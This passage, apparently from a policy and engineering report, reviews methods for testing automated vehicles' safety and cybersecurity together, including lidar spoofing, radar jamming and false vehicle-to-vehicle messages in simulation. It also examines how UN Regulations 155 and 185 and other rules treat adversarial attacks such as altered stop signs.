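| Given | The road is clear and a car is close behind | Lidar registers a slope as an obstacle | Somebody adds false lidar points |
| Not given | A pedestrian is ahead | The detector misses dark clothing | An intruder deletes the pedestrian from the object list |
| Given too late | A pedestrian is close | A computer is overloaded | An intruder floods the network |
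| Ended too soon | The taxi is still approaching the pedestrian | The tracker drops the pedestrian | An intruder sends a false release command |

The two causes in each row violate the same constraint, so one test measure can serve both. In the first row, the false lidar points can cause an unsafe command even though every message inside the car is authentic. An analysis that looked only for forged messages would miss this.

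*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) notes that STPA-Sec lacked categories for losses unrelated to safety and gave no guidance on finding the causes of security problems. A later method, STPA-SafeSec, addressed both gaps. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), existing STPA studies concentrate on modules of conventional driving systems and do not comprehensively analyze end-to-end ones. Engineers can examine the braking command that an end-to-end network outputs, but the network may contain no intermediate commands to trace it back to.

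### When safety and security measures conflict

In *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues use automotive braking systems to show how separate hazard and threat analyses can produce requirements that interact badly, for example when a security feature compromises a safety requirement.

The taxi's engineers could guard against false commands by making the brake computer check where each command came from. If a check takes five milliseconds, the taxi travels about six centimetres in that time at 40 km/h, which hardly matters. But if 40 false commands are waiting ahead of a genuine one, the delay grows to 200 milliseconds, and the taxi travels another 2.2 metres before it starts to brake. Testers would find this problem only by measuring the stopping distance during the attack. They would miss it if they only counted how many false commands got through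 or tested the brakes on a quiet network.

The engineers must also decide what the taxi should do when a braking command fails the check. If the taxi ignores the command, an error in the checking software could prevent it from stopping for a pedestrian. If it brakes anyway, an intruder can stop it at will. The hazard analysis supports braking when in doubt and the threat analysis supports ignoring the command, so the engineers cannot rely on either one alone. The taxi could consult a separate radar measurement before deciding, but this takes more time.

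Software updates are another source of conflict. Doms, Rauch and colleagues (2018), in *Highly Automated Driving*, explain that a safe system should stay unchanged so that its safety measures keep working as expected, while a secure one needs regular updates to remove new vulnerabilities. An update can also be dangerous if it succeeds on one of the car's computers and fails on another. In that case, they write, the car should return completely to the old version.

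### From joint analysis to test cases

For a long time, researchers wrote much more about analysing safety and security together than about testing them together. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020) classified 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 that dealt with both. Thirty-three focused on requirements, 28 on architecture and design, and only three on testing. Of those three, one was about cars and two were about marine systems. The search covered only model-based engineering, so it may have missed some test studies.

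*SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for deriving attack tests from a hazard analysis. In its main example, a roadside transmitter warns an automated car about roadworks, and the car must hand control back to its driver in time. The researchers considered how three functions, including the warning, could fail, such as by coming too late or not at all. They produced 29 hazard ratings and six safety goals. They rated a missing warning, which could lead the car to hit road workers, as ASIL C.

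The researchers then matched the safety goals with types of attack and wrote 23 attack descriptions. Each states the situation in which the attack begins, the countermeasure that should stop it, and how a tester can tell whether the attack succeeded. Testers also start from the threat library and check that every threat has either an attack description or a written reason for leaving it out.

Combining the two analyses drew attention to attacks that encryption and authentication do not stop. For example, an attacker could replay a genuine warning from another location, and too many unintended warnings would violate a safety goal. A security team that tested only whether the car rejects forged messages would miss such an attack. Wolschke and colleagues say that the method assures complete security testing, but it can cover only the hazards and threats that someone has listed. They did not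 carry out any of the attacks, so the example does not show how a car would respond.

Engineers can also derive tests in which a fault and an attack occur at the same time. In *From HARA and TARA to Risk-Based Safety and Security Dependency Testing*, Trentinaglia, Fockel and colleagues describe software that calculates minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that can cause a hazard. In their example, an emergency braking system compares camera data with radar data. The calculation indicates that the car will fail to brake only if somebody tampers with the camera data while the radar gives wrong values.

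Testers then check whether both events are necessary. If the car fails to brake with only the camera data altered, a safeguard is not working as intended. Separate teams might never test the full combination, because the security team would attack the camera with the radar working and the safety team would disturb the radar with genuine camera data. A cut set with two events needs up to three tests, one for each event and one for the pair, but a cut set with five events needs up to 31 (2⁵ − 1). The 2024 white paper, written jointly with the test-equipment company dSPACE, demonstrates the method with dSPACE's tools and reports no test results.

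### Sensor attacks in the SOTIF cycle

*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) adds sensor attacks to the ISO 21448 cycle of finding hazardous scenarios and improving the design.

One study applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an emergency braking system with radar, cameras and lidar. It derived 21 unsafe control actions and 15 hazard scenarios from five safety constraints. It then sorted published sensor attacks into 11 types by effect and linked them to the hazard scenarios, producing 102 attack scenarios.

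Shimizu and colleagues' simulator also includes 278 variations of the braking tests used by the Japanese and European car-assessment programmes. Running every attack scenario in every variation would take 28,356 simulations, even with only one setting for each attack. They published examples for only one attack, radar jamming, in a scenario where a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles into the path of a car travelling at 25 km/h.

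When the car used only radar, strong enough interference caused it to hit the pedestrian. When the car also used its camera, it stopped in time under the one attack setting reported. This result supports using different types of sensor, but the attack did not interfere with the camera.

The researchers also varied how many detections the tracking software needed before it accepted an object. Requiring detections in two out of two sensing periods led to fewer crashes under attack than requiring them in nine out of 12, but sometimes made the car brake too early. If a sensing period lasts a tenth of a second, the stricter rule takes at least 0.7 seconds longer to accept a pedestrian, and at 25 km/h the car travels almost five metres in that time. A team trying to reduce needless braking might choose the stricter rule without noticing that it made jamming more dangerous, while a team that tested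 only under attack might choose the looser rule and miss the early braking.

### A shuttle tested with and without an attack

In *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology for Autonomous Driving Algorithms*, Malayjerdi, Roberts and colleagues (2022) first measured how reliable a real vehicle's software was in ordinary operation, then attacked it. The vehicle was iseAuto, a low-speed shuttle that Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) runs on its campus. It senses its surroundings with lidar and runs an older version of Autoware with the OpenPlanner path planner.

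The researchers built a digital twin, a virtual copy of the shuttle and the campus, in the CARLA simulator. In this setup, called software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software ran on a desktop computer and received simulated sensor data. In every scenario, the shuttle had to overtake a slower vehicle. A drive counted as a success only if the shuttle finished within 40 seconds without colliding, braking in an emergency or coming within half a metre of the other vehicle.

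After 300 exploratory runs, the researchers chose 15 scenarios that differed in the other vehicle's speed and initial distance. They ran each scenario 50 times without an attack. The shuttle succeeded in 43.9% of these 750 runs and collided in 20.4%. The paper reports safety violations in 66.1% of the runs, but the unsuccessful outcomes in its results table add up to 56.1%.

The researchers then simulated a roadside attack that added false points to the shuttle's lidar data. They used the scenario with the highest success rate and the one with the lowest, and tested nine attack settings 50 times in each:

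| Outcome | Best scenario, no attack | Best scenario, attack | Worst scenario, no attack | Worst scenario, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 86% | 27.8% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Collision | 4% | 34.2% | 18% | 22.0% |
| Came too close | 0% | 22.4% | 40% | 35.3% |
| Emergency braking, passing lane | 4% | 9.8% | 8% | 20.0% |
| Emergency braking, driving lane | 2% | 3.3% | 6% | 2.0% |
| Did not finish | 4% | 2.4% | 18% | 13.3% |

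The attack figures are averages over all nine settings in the best scenario but only six in the worst. For the other three settings, the published table shows zero for every outcome, including success, which is impossible if the runs took place. The paper's own average of 4.9% success in the worst scenario includes those zeros.

The ordinary drives are needed to judge how much the attack changed. In the worst scenario, more than nine runs in ten failed under attack, but nine in ten had also failed without it. In the best scenario, 86% of runs succeeded without an attack, and the attack lowered the success rate by an average of 58 percentage points. Success under attack ranged from 10% to 82% depending on the attack setting, so at least one setting had little effect.

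Some ordinary conditions led to more collisions than the attack did. Without any attack, the shuttle collided in 64% of runs when the other vehicle was faster and started farther away. In the best scenario, the most harmful attack setting caused collisions in 54% of runs. A security team working alone might have focused on the lidar while the shuttle still could not overtake safely in normal traffic.

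The combined tests also linked safety failures to security failures. Malayjerdi and colleagues found that OpenPlanner did not properly predict the other vehicle's movement when the shuttle cut back in. Under attack, the software treated the false points as an obstacle and ruled out the paths on that side, which forced the shuttle to cut in and exposed the same weakness. Better prediction might therefore reduce collisions both with and without an attacker. Similarly, when the shuttle's suspension let the body tilt in a turn, the lidar software could mistake the ground for an obstacle, and the researchers expected false points to make this worse. They warned that filtering out more points could harm perception in normal driving.

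The two sets of attack runs added 900 simulations, for a total of 1,950. At about 100 seconds each, they would take around 54 hours. The attack had four properties with three values each, or 81 combinations, from which the researchers selected nine using a statistical plan called a Taguchi design. Testing all 81 in both scenarios would have taken 8,100 runs and about 225 hours. With only nine combinations, however, the researchers cannot separate the effect of one property from the effects of others acting together. The attack's effect in the 13 remaining scenarios is also unknown.

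Five drives with the real shuttle add little statistical evidence. For safety, the researchers had the shuttle try to overtake a parked car. In two drives without an attack, it succeeded once and came within 42 centimetres of the car once. In two drives under attack, it succeeded once and came within 38 centimetres once. In the fifth drive, after the researchers adjusted the attack, it came within 32 centimetres. Differences of a few centimetres between single drives could easily be due to chance.

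OpenPlanner's developers acknowledged that their software was still under development and said it was new to receive security results together with safety results. The research has continued at TalTech. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025) includes a tool that combines a search for difficult driving scenarios with altered sensor data.

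### False messages in simulated traffic

An attack can also endanger people who are not near the car it deceives. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated traffic in which vehicles exchange radio messages about hazards and their own positions and speeds. They ran 11 one-hour cases: one without an attack, nine that each had a different group of attacks, and one with all nine groups together. Each case had 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 could send false information, and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received.

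There were 66 collisions without an attack and 105 when attackers falsified speed and related motion data. In one of the 105 collisions, a stationary vehicle reported that it was moving fast, and the car behind accelerated into it. Seventeen of the 105 involved a car that was acting on a false message. The other 88 are still 22 more than occurred without an attack, which could reflect indirect effects of the attack or chance.

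In the remaining attack cases, the number of collisions ranged from six fewer to ten more than without an attack. Gaber and colleagues ran each case only once, with the same random seeds. If collisions occurred independently, a count of 66 would typically vary by about eight (√66) by chance, so chance could explain most of these differences but is less likely to explain the increase of 39.

Counting only collisions would also have missed some of the danger. With all the attacks combined, there were again 66 collisions, but encounters in which two vehicles were less than 1.5 seconds from colliding rose from 794 to 859.

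The researchers also traced a reaction from one vehicle to another. An attacker's false message made car A start moving. Car A then reported its movement, and this report made car B accelerate. A security test that looked only for false messages would not flag car A's report, because it was accurate. Testers can see the effect of the attack only if they follow the traffic afterwards.

The campaign took about 33 to 44 hours of computing, at three to four hours per case. Its crash counts are not estimates for real roads, because one vehicle in five was an attacker and the researchers turned off the simulator's usual safe-speed check whenever a message-based command controlled a car. They also turned off message security, although authentication would not stop an authorised vehicle from sending false data.

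### Test tracks and real hardware

Simulation makes thousands of test runs practical, but real hardware may respond differently. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to use both simulation and real hardware in *Black-Box Testing for Security-Informed Safety of Automated Driving Systems*. The European research project VALU3S adopted it as a method for independent assessors who cannot inspect a car's software.

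Assessors first attack the car on a test track and record how it reacts, for instance by slowing down, switching to a backup system or swerving. They then replay this reaction in simulated traffic to find situations where it would be dangerous. With 20 attacks and 50 traffic situations, testing every combination on a track would take 1,000 drives. With this method, assessors would need 20 drives to record the reactions, up to 1,000 simulations, and further track tests only for the most critical combinations.

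The method could expose dangers that neither kind of test would find alone. A slow stop after an attack may look safe on an empty track but be dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind. However, a recorded reaction cannot adapt to the simulated traffic, whereas a real car might brake differently if it detected the lorry. VALU3S's *Assessment of cybersecurity-informed safety* acknowledges that the validity of the simulation is unproven and that there is still no method for recording the reaction in a form the simulator can use. The claim that the method reduces the number of tests is plausible but needs a full trial.

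Volvo Construction Equipment and Mälardalen University in Sweden have tried a related method on hardware. In *Towards a holistic approach to security validation of construction machinery*, Hariharan, Erséus and colleagues combine known threats and safety hazards in one library, select the attacks that could affect safety, and write test cases for them. Engineers run the tests on the hardware-in-the-loop equipment they already use for other purposes and pass the results to security specialists. They update the library as new vulnerabilities become known.

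Hariharan and colleagues demonstrated one attack, which flooded the network of a real control unit while the test equipment simulated the rest of the machine. Messages about critical functions, such as the hydraulics, arrived late. An ordinary fault test might have covered a lost message but not a deliberately overloaded network. Reusing the equipment kept the cost down, but a single demonstration cannot show how many dangerous attacks the library would miss. The researchers inferred the danger to people from the delays and did not measure a machine's movement. Because they studied construction machinery, the result supports the test procedure more than any conclusion about cars.

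### Would merging the two disciplines weaken both?

Car companies had established safety procedures long before they added security analysis, and separate departments often still handle the two. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles* argues for separating the functions and making clear who is responsible for each, because they deal with different risks under different standards. It still calls for the teams to work together more closely, especially during concept work, design and validation.

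The joint methods lend some support to the worry about fully merging safety and security. SAHARA passes a threat to the safety engineers only if it could violate a safety goal, so the shared analysis could omit the theft of a passenger's travel history. When Wolschke and colleagues applied their method to a smartphone car key, they found 27 attacks that affected safety and only two that affected privacy, and they left privacy for future work. A security team that worked only from hazards would probably neglect privacy harms.

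Combined campaigns can also limit how freely attackers adapt. Malayjerdi and colleagues repeated the same nine attack settings to compare success rates, which is good statistical practice, but a skilled security tester would change the attack after every failure. A company that spent its whole security budget on repeatable comparisons might never discover the attack that matters most. Safety could also suffer, because rare but ordinary hazards attract less attention than dramatic hacks.

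Schmittner, Ma and colleagues propose a less drastic arrangement, in which the teams keep their own processes but interact and communicate at defined points. They see these points as groundwork for a workflow with some shared phases. This answers much of the objection, since teams can use the same driving scenarios and the same definition of a dangerous outcome without merging.

Safety practitioners seem willing to cooperate with security staff. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), an online survey, found that they saw a clear benefit in interaction between safety and security work and expected the safety of highly connected systems to depend on strong IT security. However, they thought many colleagues outside safety valued their contribution moderately at most, which suggests that joint meetings alone may not be enough. The survey did not cover security staff, who might see the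 relationship differently.

A shared set of tests would be particularly useful when a security update changes driving software that the safety team has already approved. The shuttle's 750 ordinary simulations would take about 21 hours on one desktop computer, so a team could repeat them after each update and find out within a day whether the shuttle had become worse at overtaking.

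## What approval rules ask manufacturers to prove

In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of car until a government authority has approved it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. The United Nations has separate regulations for vehicle cybersecurity and, since June 2026, for automated driving, and they require different evidence.

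### Regulation No. 155: cybersecurity

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, applies to cars, lorries and other road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit. Its requirements correspond closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434, according to the British approval authority's guidance page, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Approval involves four steps:

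1. The manufacturer shows that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning working processes for finding, rating, reducing and testing security risks. These must cover development, production and the years until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. The authority's certificate is valid for at most three years.
2. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer assesses the risks, protects the vehicle against them and tests whether the protection works.
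3. The authority checks the documents, including the test results and the handling of risks from suppliers.
4. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has put the documented measures in place. It tests a sample of them, focused on the risks that the assessment rated high.

The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete or the manufacturer's own tests are insufficient, but the regulation does not state how many tests are enough or what share of attacks may succeed.

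The official tests depend heavily on the manufacturer's own risk ratings. Suppose a manufacturer has documented 60 security measures, ten of them against high risks, and the authority tests those ten and two of the other 50. If one of the ten is missing from the vehicle, the authority will notice. If one of the other 50 is missing, the chance that the authority tests it is only 4%. So if the manufacturer rates an altered stop sign as a medium risk, the authority is unlikely to test the measure against it. If the manufacturer leaves the sign out of the assessment, the authority has no documented measure to test.

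Under the UNECE regulation, as under ISO/SAE 21434, a manufacturer could defend either including the altered sign in the assessment or leaving it out. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A laser aimed at a camera fits this fairly well, but an altered sign leaves the camera working correctly. The assessment must cover interactions with external systems, but the regulation defines a system as a set of components that implements a function, and a painted sign hardly fits that definition. An annex of threats includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor, which, like the laser, interferes with the sensor itself.

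Authorities have a procedure for settling such questions. Before granting its first approval, each authority must describe its methods and minimum performance levels in a shared database, where other authorities can comment. If they still disagree, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation they must all follow. Authorities could probably use this procedure to agree that risk assessments must cover altered signs.

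After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles in use and be able to detect attacks from their data and logs. This requirement goes further than the American crash-reporting rules, although an intruder is easier to detect from logs than an altered road sign is.

### Regulation No. 185: automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is mainly for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the parties to another agreement, including the United States, which each decide through their own procedures whether to make it national law.

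Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July to object. More than a fifth of the participating countries would have to object to stop it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate, with the rules taking effect in roughly a month.

Manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them in service. They must also present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global regulation by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity".

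The driving requirements are qualitative. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, but the draft set no numerical limit on missed objects or dangerous stops. Japan explained that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on management, the safety case and monitoring, according to the forum's records reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

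A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For the taxi, the claim might be that it stops at stop signs throughout its service area without unreasonable risk. The argument might be that the camera detects most signs in time and that a stored map supplies those it misses. The evidence would include simulated approaches, track tests and checks of the map's accuracy. An assessor would look for gaps, such as a new sign that is dirty and not yet on the map.

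If the claim extended to altered signs, the manufacturer would also need tests with those signs, a statement of what the attacker knew, and evidence that the map still worked as a safeguard.

Authorities can check a manufacturer's claims with confirmatory tests. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs in spring 2026 would let them choose scenarios based on the safety case and run them in simulation. The scenarios could fall inside, at the edge of or outside the system's operating conditions, and could presumably include an altered road sign. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, pointed out that the draft global regulation would let each country decide whether to carry out confirmatory tests.

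Some requirements may also be difficult to assess. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement.

### Does the safety case have to cover attacks?

Security experts took part in drafting the automated-driving rules. Britain circulated draft provisions on cybersecurity and software updates in October 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). Three months later, the UN's cybersecurity group presented its views on security requirements for the rules. The United States asked that the global regulation cover cybersecurity if Regulation No. 185 did, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA informal group status report to GRVA*. In April 2026, the UN group reviewed the cyber and software requirements in the draft global regulation.

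These records show that the drafters considered cybersecurity, but leave unclear whether the safety case itself must address deliberate manipulation. The summaries by Sidley and UN News do not mention any test with adversarial inputs to perception. Neither does NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which asked the American public about the draft. This is only weak evidence that no such test is required, since a summary can omit a detailed clause.

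Two general principles in the rules could require the safety case to cover altered signs. One is that the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Such a driver would normally recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and would not notice if a sign had been altered with infrared light. If the taxi drove past either sign, it would perform worse than the human, regardless of why someone altered the sign. But guidance proposed in July 2026 describes the human driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, so a manufacturer might not have to make the comparison for each kind of sign.

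The other principle is that safety-case scenarios must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations. Researchers have published attacks on stop signs for almost a decade, so a manufacturer could hardly call such attacks in general unforeseeable. Deciding which alterations to test is much harder. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft creates "an infinite test space" because it does not explain how many scenarios are sufficient.

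Some provisions require evidence that bears on both safety and security. The required data recorder must resist unauthorised access and manipulation so that investigators can trust its record of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal on what manufacturers should report from vehicles in service. An earlier version listed safety-relevant control units that had already been compromised. The proposal would cover any cybersecurity threat to such a unit and align the reports with Regulation No. 155. This extension is useful for break-ins, but it may not cover an altered road sign, which does not obviously threaten a control unit.

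Another proposal would have one authority certify a manufacturer's management systems for cybersecurity and automated driving, and also approve the vehicle type. That authority would see both sets of evidence and could ask why neither covered altered signs. Industry groups object that manufacturers may deal with different authorities for different vehicle types, so they might need two or three approvals of the same management system.

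### Voluntary guidance and the EU AI Act

Several voluntary documents help manufacturers prepare a safety case. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems and outlines cybersecurity considerations that overlap with safety. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the safety approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, so it is more useful for analysing how a detector makes mistakes than for determining what an attacker could do.

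UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case has to address. It calls for a security plan but leaves the technical detail to other standards, and it sets no pass marks for driving. A manufacturer could use these documents to connect its safety and security evidence, but would still have to choose which attacks to test and decide what counts as a good enough result.

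In 2021, ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to asking for attack tests by recommending systematic, repeated security validation of the AI models and data used in automated driving. They wanted this to cover deceptive inputs, manipulated training data and unexpected situations. Their advice is not binding and does not include a standard test.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including with adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause a model to make mistakes. This duty does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because the Act leaves them under the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under those laws.

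The robustness duty could therefore come to cover driverless cars through an amendment to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. "Take into account" is a weaker obligation than "apply", so the Commission could still decide not to require a specific attack test.

### American practice

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. American vehicle safety standards must be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a car complies. A safety case is difficult to fit into such a standard because two competent assessors may disagree about whether its argument is convincing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, although the text may still influence American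 regulators and companies.

NHTSA relies mainly on investigations and recalls once vehicles are on the road. The 2015 Jeep recall shows that this approach can work for a software flaw, but the recall began only after outsiders had demonstrated an attack.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it proposed 15 topics, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. They include safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods, but none is specifically about cybersecurity. The agency could still cover attacks under testing or data governance, and it is accepting comments until at least July 2027.

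### Should regulators prescribe attack tests?

The main argument for flexible safety cases is that automated vehicles differ too much for one set of tests. For example, a limit on how often an object detector could miss an altered sign would make little sense for an end-to-end system without a separate detector. Japan has asked for further work on end-to-end systems because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to reproduce their behaviour. Testing the whole car avoids part of this problem, since an assessor can see whether it stops without knowing how the software is built.

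Software also changes faster than regulations. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, another set of organisational processes covering data, model development, testing and updates. It would remove the need for tests designed for particular AI products and for new approvals after model updates. This would save time, but a company could follow every step and still release an update that makes a detector easier to fool with altered signs.

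Both industry and consumer groups have doubts about relying on documents. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that regulating a company's internal processes sets no minimum level of safety, and it wants objective performance criteria based on driving scenarios. It also opposes having a government approve safety cases before deployment, and believes that no country has the technical capacity to assess them in the depth proposed in the draft.

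Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, worries that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if the manufacturer alone decides whether it is convincing. It wants enforceable standards and independent assessment. In its survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. The proposed test concerned ordinary detection, so a car could pass it and still miss an altered sign.

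If approval rules prescribed attack tests, every manufacturer would have to examine the altered sign, even if its safety and security teams each thought the other was responsible for it. Authorities could also compare cars, and buyers would not have to depend on researchers who test a few unnamed models.

The disadvantage of a fixed test is that manufacturers can prepare for it. Suppose a regulation specified ten altered signs and required the car to stop in 95% of approaches to them. A manufacturer could train its detector on those ten signs and pass, even if an eleventh alteration still fooled the detector every time. Updating the list would help, but attackers could change their methods faster than governments could amend the regulation.

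A regulator could instead prescribe the test procedure and let independent testers choose the alterations. The rule could fix the number of approaches, the testers' access to the software and the time they have to adapt. The testers might then report that the car ran the stop line in three of 200 approaches after they had worked on it for four weeks without access to the source code. That result would be more informative about an adaptive attacker, but a more skilled team might have caused 30 violations. Such a test could suit an authority that approves vehicles case by case. It would be harder to use in an American safety standard, where the result should not depend on who carries out the test.

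Confidentiality complicates either approach. Evidence about successful attacks would be useful to an attacker, and each additional reviewer could disclose it. SAFE (2026), an American energy and transport-policy organisation, warned that the draft global regulation's requirements for data access and reporting could create security weaknesses. Regulation No. 155 partly addresses the confidentiality problem by letting manufacturers keep some material on their own premises, as long as they open it for inspection during approval and preserve it for at least ten years after production ends.

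In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, described the new rules as the beginning of an evolving framework. A UN group will start work on the next phase in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and must deliver its proposals by January 2029. Its list of topics includes remote assistance, safety cases and end-to-end AI, but no attack test, though its parent working party plans further work on cybersecurity in 2027.
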